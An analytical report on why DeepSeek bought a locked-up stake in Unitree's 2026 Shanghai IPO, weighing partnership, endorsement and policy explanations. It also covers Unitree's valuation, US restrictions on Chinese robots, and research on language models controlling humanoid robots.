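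Yet when an investor asked whether AI would eventually have to enter the physical world, Liang agreed that embodied AI "can't be bypassed" and said it might naturally be DeepSeek's end point. He explained that ordinary people need food, clothing, housing and transport more than they need computers, so an AI meant to relieve them of labor must be able to act physically. Liang, then, sees robots as a use for general intelligence, while Song treats them as a means of reaching it.

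Liang may have changed his mind between the meeting and August. The first item in the cooperation memorandum is joint research aimed at general intelligence, which seems closer to Song's view. But that goal may reflect Wang's views as much as Liang's. In his letter to investors at the front of the prospectus, Wang calls general intelligence humanity's ultimate dream and invites them to help achieve it.

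A more modest partnership fits Liang's remarks. He told investors that DeepSeek would gladly help others with technologies outside its main line of research if it had the time and its staff were interested. He also said that assigned work should take up no more than half of his employees' time, leaving the rest for their own ideas. A few researchers curious about robots could therefore try DeepSeek's models on Unitree's machines without changing DeepSeek's priorities. They could build on the models DeepSeek has already released that handle images as well as text, including Janus and DeepSeek-VL. 宋 suggests that such tests could show whether DeepSeek's strength in language and reasoning carries over to movement and spatial understanding.

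### Why the partnership would need shares

None of this obviously requires DeepSeek to own part of Unitree. For what it spent on shares, DeepSeek could have bought about 890 humanoids at Unitree's average 2025 price, far more than a research team could use. The comparison is a little unfair, since robots wear out and DeepSeek may be able to sell the shares for more than it paid. Still, a few dozen robots would have been enough for testing and cost only a few million yuan.

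Unitree can download DeepSeek's models without any shareholding between the companies. Liang told investors that even the most advanced models would probably stay open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Robot makers already build on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described robots from Unitree's competitor UBTech lifting boxes, assembling parts and checking quality at a Zeekr car factory in March 2025. The robots ran on a model based on DeepSeek's R1, which has open weights.

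If Unitree wants DeepSeek's engineers as well as its models, it can hire them under an ordinary contract. Supporters of the partnership view therefore need to explain what DeepSeek's stake adds. Their best answers are commitment, priority and early access.

Commitment matters because joint research takes years and either side might lose interest. DeepSeek cannot sell its shares for three years, so neglecting Unitree would be embarrassing and possibly expensive. Liang seems to think about shareholders this way. He told DeepSeek's own investors that he had chosen them carefully because their interests were closely aligned with the company's and they wanted it to succeed.

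The financial incentive is tiny, however. If DeepSeek's help made Unitree worth 10% more than at the offer price, Unitree's shareholders would gain about 6.1 billion yuan in total, of which DeepSeek would get 14 million. That is trivial beside its spending on AI infrastructure, and DeepSeek would not move good engineers from its main research for so little. The shares can still work as a public gesture of good faith.

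Priority is a better answer, because Unitree can't get the time of DeepSeek's researchers by downloading the models. Liang said in the transcript that he would help even competitors reproduce DeepSeek's results, but that he would do more for partners. Many companies ask for help and DeepSeek has few people to give it, so being a partner could get Unitree help sooner than most. In return, DeepSeek might get robots, spare parts and repairs sooner, which is easier when both companies are in Hangzhou. But these advantages would come from the working relationship, which the memorandum, with its conditional preference, could have established without a share purchase.

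Early access might be the most useful of the three to engineers. Unitree could let DeepSeek try unreleased robots, or give it deeper access to their motion control than ordinary customers get. DeepSeek could let Unitree adapt a new model before its public release. That head start might be short, since Liang said he was comfortable releasing a new version every two or three months. He also said the open models were the same ones DeepSeek used in its own service. Unpublished training methods would be more useful to Unitree than early access to a model. Neither company has said it will give the other early access.

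The three answers explain the purchase as a cheap way to begin a relationship that both founders expect to matter later, but they don't show that the purchase was necessary. The dates also match the founders' timelines only loosely at best. DeepSeek can sell its stake from August 2029, the end of Wang's most optimistic range for the breakthrough. Under Liang's plan, DeepSeek might not have begun serious work on robots by then.

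## The view that the stake is mainly an endorsement and a financial holding

The purchase would make sense even if DeepSeek and Unitree never built anything together. DeepSeek may just have endorsed another famous Hangzhou company and bought shares that were very likely to rise. In that case, it would have signed the memorandum because investors of its type have to show some kind of partnership. It promised very little, though it could still work with Unitree later if that looked useful.

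Few people have argued outright that the stake is mainly an endorsement and a financial holding. 宋 comes closest. He pointed out in August that the agreement specifies no project, order or timetable, but he also thinks DeepSeek's skills could help Unitree. Most of the evidence for this view has to come from the offering documents, earlier share offerings and Unitree's share price.

### What DeepSeek put at risk

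DeepSeek spent $20.8 million on the shares while it was seeking about $8 billion from investors. The round eventually brought in $15.8 billion, and the stake cost about 0.13% of that. DeepSeek spent an average of about 52 million yuan a day on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, so the shares cost less than three days of that spending.

The sum was about 30% of DeepSeek's revenue for those seven months, and the company was making a loss. But its funding came mainly from investors, including about 51 billion yuan raised in June, so losing the whole stake would hardly have changed its plans.

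Unitree got publicity in return. On the first day of public applications for shares, the South Korean report *DeepSeek-backed Chinese Unitree Launches Subscription for IPO* (fnnews, 2026) named DeepSeek in its headline and listed Meituan, which has a 9.65% stake, further down. It also reported that the memorandum covers building DeepSeek's models and computing infrastructure into Unitree's robots, which goes well beyond the published terms.

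The publicity probably did not raise the price Unitree got for its shares. Institutions bid on 5 August, and Unitree disclosed its strategic investors the next evening, after fixing the price. Unless the news leaked, DeepSeek's name could have affected only retail applications and later trading. It may also have impressed customers and recruits, but that effect is hard to separate from general enthusiasm for robots.

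### Cooperation agreements in earlier offerings

A signed memorandum is a normal part of the paperwork on the STAR Market and does not necessarily mean that a project is starting. China Railway Construction Heavy Industry, which makes tunnelling machines, sold shares there in 2021. At least ten of its strategic investors qualified as business partners, and all ten had signed a strategic cooperation memorandum with the company.

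Some of those memoranda described substantial business. Yongda Machinery was already one of the company's five largest suppliers and made the steel structures for its tunnelling machines. Another investor belonged to a steel group that had supplied about 100,000 tonnes of steel and other materials, worth roughly 500 million yuan, in 2020.

Others were much less substantial. The state-owned operator of an industrial park in Changsha offered favorable conditions for the projects the company was building there. A state investment firm from Guangzhou offered to help the company find customers in the region. A venture capital group named companies in its portfolio that "may" cooperate with the issuer in future, for instance on new materials.

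CloudWalk's offering followed the same pattern in 2022. The law firm DeHeng described an agreement in which a Shanghai science-park company would help CloudWalk find premises and introduce it to other AI businesses. A second investor, owned by the city's Pudong district, planned a joint working group on "smart city" technology and wanted CloudWalk to advise one of its funds. A telecoms construction company agreed to share market information. DeHeng concluded that all three qualified as business partners.

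Unitree admitted DeepSeek on the same basis, in a category that also included the investment arms of an oil company and a power grid, according to 每日经济新闻. An investor would sign a memorandum whether it had a detailed research plan or only a friendly interest and some money, so the document does little to show which kind of investor DeepSeek is. Its contents could have helped, as they did with Yongda, but DeepSeek's memorandum describes no existing trade with Unitree.

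A vague memorandum can still lead to real business. In November, 胡 (2026) reported in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* that Unitree had agreed to set up a joint venture with China National Petroleum's Kunlun companies and a Beijing technology firm to sell robot systems to industry. The news came from a notice by Beijing's market regulator, which is much better evidence of joint work than the Kunlun investment arm's participation in the offering. DeepSeek and Unitree had announced nothing comparable by then.

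### Why a reserved allotment was attractive

Anyone who got Unitree shares at the offer price could expect a large paper profit within days. Gordon (2026), in *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*, explains that mainland regulators try to keep offer prices low to protect small investors, and that popular offerings often make big first-day gains. According to fnnews, new listings in China in 2026 had risen by an average of 276% on their first day. A gain of that size would have turned DeepSeek's 140.8 million yuan into about 529 million.

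The institutions' bids also suggest that the offer price was a poor guide to what people would pay later. After CITIC removed the highest bids, the median bids of fund managers, insurers and brokers were all between 152.38 and 152.50 yuan. Independent estimates of a fast-growing robot maker's value would be unlikely to agree so closely. The bidders were more likely guessing where Unitree and CITIC would set the price, since a bid outside the accepted range would get them no shares.

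A large allotment of shares was hard to get. fnnews put the public's chance of receiving any at 0.02% to 0.03%. The 313 institutions with valid bids were competing for 25.9 million shares, an average of about 83,000 each, worth 12.5 million yuan per institution. Any shares that Unitree moved to retail investors would lower that average. DeepSeek got about 11 times the institutional average because it bought through the strategic placement.

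### Liang's hedge funds and the CXMT offering

A few weeks earlier, Chinese media had reported that Liang Wenfeng was also buying into the July offering of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a memory-chip maker that raised about 58 billion yuan on the STAR Market. The reports are correct, although headlines that named Liang as the buyer were misleading.

The bidders were investment funds run by two firms that Liang controls. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋旗下公司打新长鑫科技，153只私募产品“全军出击”* (2026) reported that 153 High-Flyer funds bid 8.78 yuan a share, above the eventual price of 8.66. 格隆汇's *梁文锋，打新长鑫* (2026) reported that 41 funds from a sister firm, Zhejiang Jiuzhang, also bid. Liang owns about 85% of each firm, but funds like these generally invest clients' money.

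Liang's funds were also a small part of the bidding for ChangXin's shares, in which 10,907 accounts made valid bids. 第一财经's *113家私募打新长鑫科技获配，梁文锋旗下幻方、九章拿下私募最大份额* (2026) reported that High-Flyer received shares worth 133 million yuan. Two rival quantitative trading firms received almost exactly the same amount. Liang's allocation was the largest among private fund managers only when Jiuzhang's shares were added to High-Flyer's.

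None of this suggests that DeepSeek plans to buy into its suppliers or into Chinese technology more widely. DeepSeek was not the bidder, and the funds took part as ordinary institutions, which need no cooperation agreement. Hedge funds regularly apply for new shares because the price often rises.

The CXMT offering gives a rough idea of how much Unitree stock Liang could have got through his funds. CXMT raised about nine and a half times as much as Unitree did. If High-Flyer had received the same fraction of Unitree's offering as it did of CXMT's, it would have got about 14 million yuan of shares, a tenth of what DeepSeek got. Liang has run a hedge fund for years and would have understood the value of a reserved allotment.

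### What the holding has been worth

Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, 629% above the offer price, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). They closed more than 460% above the offer price. Gordon gives a market value of $66 billion after the first day, but that matches the opening price, and the closing price implies about $50 billion.

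The price then fell for two months. 东方财富网 (2026) reported in *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* that it reached a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October and had doubled by 10 November. By midday on 1 December it was 747.12 yuan, down 7.87% that morning. In *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*, 林 (2026) linked the drop to export controls China had announced the day before on some items related to legged robots.

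The table shows what these prices mean for DeepSeek's 933,399 shares.

| Date in 2026 | Price (yuan) | Value of holding (million yuan) | Paper gain (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering | 150.80 | 140.8 | 0 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100.00 | 1,026.7 | 886.0 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 377.1 | 236.4 |
| 10 November, during trading | 809.00 | 755.1 | 614.4 |
| 1 December, midday | 747.12 | 697.4 | 556.6 |

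At the December price, the holding was worth roughly $100 million, nearly five times its cost. On 23 November, the shares rose by the daily limit of 20% to 708 yuan (Zhang, 2026, *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*). DeepSeek's holding gained about 110 million yuan that day, more than three quarters of its original cost.

DeepSeek can't sell its shares until its lock-up ends in August 2029, and today's price may be a poor guide to the price then. When trading began, holders could sell only about 30 million shares, roughly 7% of the total. Earlier shareholders and strategic investors had to wait. When so few shares are for sale, a few eager buyers can push the price up a long way. More shares can come onto the market before DeepSeek can sell.

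Still, Unitree's share price would have to fall about 80% from its 1 December level before the stake was worth less than DeepSeek paid for it.

### How expensive Unitree is

The offer price was already high, at 219 times 2025 earnings, or 103 times excluding one-off items. The two multiples differ only in the profit figure used.

Unitree reported a net profit of 278 million yuan. Excluding one-off items, the figure was about 591 million, so those items reduced the year's profit by a net 312 million or so. Companies preparing to list often record a large charge when they give shares to staff, because accounting rules treat the shares as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. Such a charge may explain the difference here. Press reports use both profit figures, often without saying which. fnnews gives 278 million yuan, while Gordon gives 600 million.

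The multiple of 103 is the better guide to Unitree's normal business if the charges do not recur. It is still very high, and Unitree also looks expensive relative to its sales. The offer price was 35.9 times its 2025 sales, nearly twice the average for UBTech and Dobot. UBTech had sales of 2.0 billion yuan against Unitree's 1.7 billion, but its market value was 38.8 billion yuan against Unitree's 61 billion. Unitree's profits justify some of the gap.

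At the 1 December share price, these ratios were about 178 times sales and 512 times earnings excluding one-off items, or close to 1,090 times earnings including them. Sales growth was also slowing. Xinhua reported sales of about 1.15 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 48.5% from a year earlier. First-quarter sales had grown by 68%, so second-quarter growth must have been well below 48%.

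Gordon describes other risks to the holding. Analysts at the bank HSBC wrote in July that the rise in humanoid shipments was unlikely to last another one to two years unless robot makers' AI models improved significantly. Late that month the United States, which had provided 18% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, banned new foreign-made robots. DeepSeek has to hold its shares despite these risks. HSBC's warning also gives DeepSeek a small financial reason to want Unitree's AI to improve, whether or not DeepSeek's engineers do the work.

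### Three years and a corporate buyer

The lock-up is the best evidence against a purely financial motive. Comparable investors in Unitree could sell after 12 months, as could the CloudWalk investors other than the sponsor's arm. An investor that cared only about profit would want the same freedom. DeepSeek agreed to wait two years longer, and there is no sign that it got a lower price or a meaningfully larger allotment in exchange. Unitree may have insisted on the longer period, but DeepSeek could have refused and would have lost little by staying out.

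However, a long lock-up is compatible with an endorsement, because DeepSeek's name would help Unitree less if everyone expected DeepSeek to sell within a year.

DIGITIMES stressed that DeepSeek itself was the buyer, but this is weaker evidence that the stake serves DeepSeek's business. The category was open only to large companies and their subsidiaries, and investors could not buy on someone else's behalf, so Liang could not simply have substituted High-Flyer's clients for DeepSeek. If he wanted a large allotment, DeepSeek was the natural buyer whatever his motive.

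The small size of the stake also counts against profit as the main reason. DeepSeek's paper gain on 1 December exceeded its revenue for the first seven months of 2026, but was only about half a percent of what investors put into the company in the autumn. A gain that small gave Liang little reason to tie DeepSeek's name to another company's share price for three years. Goodwill and a chance to work with Unitree later are more plausible motives, and DeepSeek could have had both in mind without planning a particular project.

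## The view that Chinese policy and capital markets are drawing AI and robotics together

DeepSeek may have bought its stake in Unitree partly because Chinese policy and the Chinese stock market made the purchase easy. An August commentary in DIGITIMES described the purchase as an example of China's "hard-tech financing", meaning the funding of difficult physical technology such as chips and robots.

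The Chinese government has made embodied AI a national priority, and the Shanghai exchange gave Unitree a fast review. State investors put money into both robot makers and AI developers. The placement rules give an AI developer a reason to sign a cooperation agreement with a robot maker if it wants shares in that company. American restrictions push both DeepSeek and Unitree toward customers, suppliers and partners at home.

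This view explains well why the deal took the odd form of a tiny shareholding with a vague memorandum attached. Without a share placement reserved for business partners, two companies that wanted to work together would probably have just signed a contract.

### Embodied AI as a national priority

Embodied AI first appeared in the Chinese government's annual work report in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). The current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes it among the "future industries" that the state wants to prepare for early. The plan also provides for ways to increase funding for these industries and share their risks. Risk-sharing matters for robots because nobody yet knows which approach to robot models will work, and a lender is more likely to back an unproven approach if somebody else will bear part of the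 loss.

Xinhua gives no sums for these mechanisms, which also cover other industries. The plan probably matters most to local governments, state funds and regulators, who learn from it which kinds of company they can safely support.

Chinese officials also speak of AI and robots together. China Daily describes robotics, AI-related products and innovative drugs as the three new drivers of export growth, after electric cars, batteries and solar panels. The science minister, Yin Hejun, has said all three new drivers could become pillar industries. China exported 6.29 billion yuan of industrial robots in the first half of 2026, up 18.6% from a year earlier. It became a net exporter of them only in 2025.

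Many companies have responded. Xinhua counts more than 140 makers of humanoids in China, and 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong in August. According to its prospectus, Unitree also owns part of Hangzhou Embodied Intelligence Pilot Base Technology. A pilot base helps companies take a product from the laboratory to mass production.

### How Unitree listed so quickly

The STAR Market's entry rules are a form of industrial policy. A company has to belong to a favored field, which for Unitree was "high-end equipment", and meet requirements for research and growth. Unitree easily met them all.

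| Test | Minimum | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending over three years | 5% of revenue, or 80 million yuan | 264.9 million yuan |
| Research staff | 10% of employees | 35.7% |
| Invention patents used in the business | 7 | 20 |
| Revenue | 25% annual growth, or 300 million yuan in the latest year | 227% annual growth |

Because some of Wang's shares carry extra votes, Unitree also needed an expected market value of at least 10 billion yuan. Investors had valued it at 12.7 billion in June 2025.

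The exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it 73 days later, on 1 June. China Daily, citing the China Securities Journal, calls this a record pace. But Unitree had already gone through the STAR Market's pre-review, in which a company privately shows the exchange a draft and answers questions before formally applying. The 73 days exclude that work, so the figure makes the exchange's review look faster than it was. Trading began 79 days after the committee's approval, five months after the exchange accepted the application.

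A fast review still helped Unitree. Its growth was slowing and interest in robots was high, so if the review had taken another year, the company might have had to sell shares in a weaker market. The offer price valued it at 61 billion yuan, nearly five times its value fourteen months earlier.

However, the fast review does little to explain DeepSeek's involvement. Unitree's prospectus to the listing committee named the sponsor's arm as a strategic investor and said any others would be disclosed later. DeepSeek's name became public two months after the committee's decision. Unitree met the entry tests without DeepSeek, and having a famous AI company as an investor does not count toward them.

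### State money in both companies

State investors took a large part of the strategic placement. Excluding CITIC's compulsory purchase, the national pension fund and the three state-owned companies paid about 549 million yuan, which was 45% of the placement but only 9% of the whole offering. DeepSeek paid about a quarter as much as they did.

Two government-backed funds invested in Unitree before DeepSeek became widely known. The China Internet Investment Fund was a shareholder before Unitree's 2024 funding rounds, and the Beijing Robotics Industry Development Investment Fund joined during them. According to the prospectus, the Beijing fund owned 3.96% of Unitree in May 2025 and the internet fund owned 2.22%.

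State investors provided 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, or roughly 28 billion yuan, about fifty times what state investors paid in Unitree's placement. DIGITIMES reported in November that China Mobile and China Telecom were among the investors. China Telecom had also bought Unitree shares in the placement, and a China Mobile fund was already a Unitree shareholder. Tencent, a private company, has also invested in both DeepSeek and Unitree.

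These overlapping investors are the best evidence that Chinese capital is drawing the two industries together. China Telecom, for example, owns stakes in an AI developer and a robot maker and could buy from both, so it has an interest in their working together. It could introduce their engineers to each other or ask for a joint product.

But the overlap probably did not cause DeepSeek's purchase. The second round closed in October, more than two months after DeepSeek paid for its Unitree shares. Companies as large as Tencent and China Telecom also invest in many technology businesses, so it is unsurprising that two of the most famous share some investors.

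Unitree did not need state money to sell its shares, since institutions wanted far more than they could get. State companies are more useful to it as customers than as investors, because they can place orders for years and have many sites for robots to inspect, whereas DeepSeek has none. The joint venture that Unitree agreed to form with China National Petroleum's Kunlun companies is a better example of policy at work than Kunlun's share purchase, because it could create lasting demand for robots.

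Chinese policy does not always help Unitree, as the export controls announced at the end of November showed.

### American restrictions

Unitree warned in its prospectus that the United States might raise tariffs, put it on a list that restricts purchases from it, or limit its access to technology. It said these measures could slow its growth abroad and even cause its results to decline.

Unitree's sales outside mainland China more than tripled in 2025, to 732 million yuan, but their share of its total sales fell from 56% to 44% because sales within China grew more than fivefold. The company was therefore becoming less dependent on foreign buyers before the American measures of 2026. The United States is an important market for Unitree, but it makes most of its foreign sales elsewhere.

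The first measure came on 8 June, a week after the listing committee's approval, when the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. The list is called 1260H, after a section of a 2021 defense law. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026) put the new total at 188 companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT. In December 2025, Congress had encouraged the Pentagon to list Unitree, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon had briefly published the update in February, then withdrawn it without a clear explanation (Сизов, 2026, *Пентагон заявляє, що Alibaba, Baidu, BYD та Unitree підтримують китайську армію*).

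The listing bars direct contracts with the Pentagon from 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). This has little direct effect on a company that sells mostly to universities and technology firms. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that listed companies worry more about their reputations and tougher sanctions later. Beijing called the list "discriminatory", according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026).

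The second measure, from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), matters much more to Unitree's sales. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which makes new models ineligible for authorization. The category includes humanoids and four-legged robots, which make up over 90% of Unitree's sales.

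The rule on foreign robots is narrower than press accounts of a "ban" may suggest. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the FCC (2026) explained that shops may still import and sell models it has already authorized, that owners may keep using their robots, and that the rule does not affect federal government purchases. The effect on Unitree will therefore grow as its current models age, which could happen fast, since the company brought out four series of humanoids in less than three years.

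The Pentagon can exempt a robot it considers safe, but it is unlikely to do so for a company it has just put on its military list. The rule applies to every foreign country, but it is widely seen as aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused Washington of protectionism.

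Congress was considering further limits. The House passed its annual defense bill on 22 July (Cleary Gottlieb, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). Section 163 would forbid the Pentagon to buy, lease or operate humanoids linked to China and other designated adversaries, but would not restrict commercial sales (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026). The bill would also require the Pentagon to start considering whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House Passed NDAA*.

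That last provision comes from the GUARD Act, a separate bill that John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, introduced on 3 June. It would give security agencies a year to decide whether the communications equipment in certain humanoids and four-legged robots is an unacceptable risk. If they missed the deadline, the FCC would have to add all of that equipment to the Covered List, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*. The FCC's decision in July achieved much of this without legislation.

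| Measure | Effect on Unitree | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list | No direct Pentagon contracts | Contract ban from 30 June 2026 |
| FCC Covered List | No new models in the US market without an exemption | Added 28 July 2026 |
| House defense bill | No Pentagon use of its humanoids | Passed the House 22 July 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Security review, with listing by default | In committee in early September 2026 |

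All these measures were under way before DeepSeek's purchase became public on 6 August, so none began as a response to it. When DeepSeek bought the stake, it knew that Unitree was on a Pentagon list and had just lost the right to sell new models in the United States. Liang's hedge funds had taken part in CXMT's offering in July, a month after the Pentagon listed that company too, so he evidently did not regard a Pentagon listing as a reason to stay away.

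American policy affects DeepSeek mainly by restricting its supply of advanced processors. Both companies therefore have reasons to look for partners in China. But neither can do much about the other's main difficulty, since DeepSeek cannot replace Unitree's American customers and Unitree cannot supply processors.

### Security and military allegations

The American case against Unitree rests on several different claims, and some are much stronger than others.

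The most general argument is that any robot with cameras and a network connection is a security risk if a foreign company controls its software. The cameras on a humanoid in a factory record the layout and the people, and anyone who takes the robot over can also move it. The security agencies whose findings the FCC published argue that hostile actors could use the data robots collect to watch Americans, and could take control of the machines remotely. The agencies were describing what is possible with foreign-produced robots in general, and did not accuse Unitree of any particular act.

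Moolenaar goes further, saying that Chinese robots contain backdoors, hidden access points that outsiders can use for espionage, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*. He also says that Unitree and similar companies have close ties to the Chinese military and spend their revenue on developing weaponized robots. If true, these claims would be far more serious than a general weakness in networked machines, but they need support from technical evidence or actual contracts, and the quoted remarks include neither.

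Unitree presents itself as a civilian business, but a buyer can put a four-legged inspection robot to military use without the maker's help. Alibaba and Baidu, which are also on the Pentagon's list, have flatly denied being military companies, according to Сизов.

Moolenaar's third charge is that "generous state subsidies" let Unitree sell at artificially low prices. In the first quarter of 2026, Unitree recorded 5.6 million yuan of government grants as one-off income, or about 1.3% of its revenue, down from 8.6 million yuan a year earlier. The figure leaves out grants that Unitree treats as part of its normal business, as well as any state help to its suppliers or customers, so total support may be considerably larger. Still, Unitree's gross margin in 2025 was 60%, which a company selling below cost would not have.

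American critics and Chinese state media both attribute the rise of Chinese robots to Beijing's planning. At a House hearing in July, the head of an American trade association for uncrewed vehicles said China was applying its drone "playbook" to robots, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). Xinhua presents the industry's growth as the fulfilment of a national blueprint. Both have reason to exaggerate the role of planning, since the association's members could gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals and Xinhua belongs to the state whose plans it praises.

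### Why DeepSeek and why Unitree

Policy can explain why a Chinese robot maker found it easy to list and raise money in 2026, but it is much less useful for explaining why DeepSeek bought shares in Unitree. The Five-Year Plan favors the whole industry, which has 140 humanoid makers, and any large AI developer could have applied to be a business partner. Tencent, which also develops large models, took part too. Unitree's fame, its position as the first humanoid maker to list in mainland China and its location in Hangzhou explain DeepSeek's choice better than the plan does.

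Officials might have encouraged the purchase privately, but the terms of the placement give no evidence of it. DeepSeek got no special price or allotment, and the state investors' shorter lock-ups show that a three-year lock-up was not a general condition of taking part in a national project. State shareholders in DeepSeek could not have forced the decision by vote either, since Liang controlled nearly all the votes.

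Influence in China does not depend on votes alone. DeepSeek was preparing its own listing on the STAR Market and would apply to the same exchange that had just approved Unitree. It also needed permits, land and electricity for its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its founder, Liang, therefore had good reason to be seen supporting one of the country's best-known technology companies, especially when the stake cost him so little. He could have recognised this without any official asking him to buy.

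## Whether a language-model developer can help robots work in unfamiliar places

General-purpose language models became much better at controlling robots in autumn 2026, which makes a technical partnership more plausible than it was when DeepSeek bought its shares. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within weeks researchers were using it to control robot arms and humanoids. By late November, language models held the top two places in a robot-control index, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

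However, the recent gains came from OpenAI and Anthropic, not DeepSeek. Even the best general models are slow at operating a robot and fail at much of the object handling that housework requires. How much DeepSeek could help Unitree depends on which parts of the work resemble building a language model and whether DeepSeek's models are good at those parts.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

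Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen to put a cup in the sink. A vision-language-action model first converts the camera images and the words into lists of numbers. A neural network processes the two together, so it can connect the word "cup" with the right part of the picture. It outputs a short sequence of movements, such as the positions the arm joints should pass through over the next moment. The robot makes these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink.

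The network learns the whole process of turning images and words into movements, without engineers writing separate instructions for finding the cup, gripping it and carrying it. Unitree defines this kind of model the same way in its prospectus.

Motion control then has to make the body carry out the movement. When the robot stretches an arm over the sink, its weight shifts forward, and its legs and torso must compensate. *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for Unitree's G1 that makes these adjustments 50 times a second, keeping the robot upright while following a planned position for every joint.

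They also measured how much the controller matters. Programs with built-in solutions to a set of simulated tasks succeeded 97.9% of the time with this controller, but only 27.9% and 12.9% with two others. The weaker controllers were bad at the small sideways and backward steps that line a robot up with a table. One covered only 6% of the distance when told to step sideways, so the robot stopped where it could not reach the object, and a better robot model would not have fixed that. The result supports the idea that a good "brain" needs a good "cerebellum", although the researchers had trained the best controller themselves and did not need Unitree's.

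A general language model can also run a robot by choosing from a set of ready-made skills, much as a chatbot calls a search engine, instead of producing the movements itself. To move the cup, it might call a walking skill with the table as the destination, a grasping skill with a point on the cup, the walking skill again and finally a placing skill. After each one, it gets a new image and a report of what happened, so it can try another grip if the cup slipped.

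*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) describes a system for the G1 that uses GPT-6 Astra as the planner and has skills for walking, picking up, putting down and opening drawers. The researchers can replace the language model with a better one and keep the skills, but the robot can do only what the skills cover. In Lu and colleagues' system, each command also runs to the end before the model sees another image, so the model can't react if someone moves a cup in the meantime.

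Anthropic found in tests that earlier language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

A world model instead predicts the result of a movement. Given a picture of a full cup and a plan to drag it by the rim, a good one would predict a spill, and the robot could choose another movement. Some developers train one network to predict both future images and movements. DeepSeek is less likely to help Unitree with world models, since Liang told investors that the company would not work on them for now.

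### What carries over from language models

Vision-language-action models usually start as vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The developer takes a model that can already recognise a cup and interpret a request, and trains it further on examples of robots at work. A company that makes no robots may therefore still have something useful to offer a robot maker.

The work of Lu and colleagues shows how familiar that training would look to DeepSeek's engineers. They took Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They then collected 500 successful simulated runs of each of five basic jobs:

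- picking up and placing objects
- carrying a box between pieces of furniture
- walking around obstacles to a goal
- opening and closing drawers and cabinets
- opening a room door

Each run became a long sequence of instructions, images and commands, and the model learned to predict the next command from everything before it. Language models learn to predict text in essentially the same way.

Lu and colleagues tested the result on two sets of simulated tasks called SIMPLE and HumanoidArena. None of the training examples came from HumanoidArena.

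| Training given to Qwen3.8-27B | Success on SIMPLE | Success on HumanoidArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Five basic jobs | 51.1% | 42.5% |
| Ten examples of each SIMPLE task | 95.0% | 18.8% |
| Basic jobs and SIMPLE examples | 98.9% | 28.8% |

A capable language model was almost useless on SIMPLE until it had learned how a humanoid's body works, including how far it can reach and when it has to crouch. Even the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, with no robot training, succeeded in only 12.2% of the SIMPLE runs. If a DeepSeek model behaved the same way, connecting it to a G1 would achieve little by itself, and the training would be the valuable part. Song made the same argument in August.

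In the table, adding examples of the SIMPLE tasks raised success on them to close to 100% but lowered success on HumanoidArena from 42.5% to 28.8%. Every SIMPLE example began with an object on a table in front of the robot, and the model became dependent on that arrangement. A developer can get an excellent test score by collecting examples of the tested tasks and still end up with a robot that adapts worse to other tasks.

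A language model's programming skill is also useful for training robots. Lu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write the programs that performed the example runs, so the model produced much of the robot's training material without controlling the robot. DeepSeek's models also write code, and Unitree could use them this way without help from DeepSeek's staff.

Both fields use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Researchers use it in simulation to train robots' motion control, and DeepSeek (2026) reports using more of it than before in training V4.1 Flash. Errors cause more trouble when a robot trains on real objects. A language model can attempt a thousand mathematics problems at once and get most of them wrong without harm, whereas if a robot drops a thousand cups, someone has to replace them and clean up. Simulation avoids this problem only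 to the extent that it reproduces real friction, weight and deformation.

DeepSeek is best known for getting models to reason step by step, but the value of this skill to a robot is less certain. After training, Lu and colleagues' models did worse on SIMPLE when they wrote out their reasoning, with the best model's success rate falling from 98.9% to 89.4%. This was mainly because the model would select a point on the table behind a box, mistake it for part of the box, and then calculate carefully from the wrong position. On HumanoidArena, the same model did better with reasoning, scoring 38.8% with it and 28.8% without. Lu and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the model detects a bad measurement and measures again. A company with DeepSeek's experience could probably help design such training.

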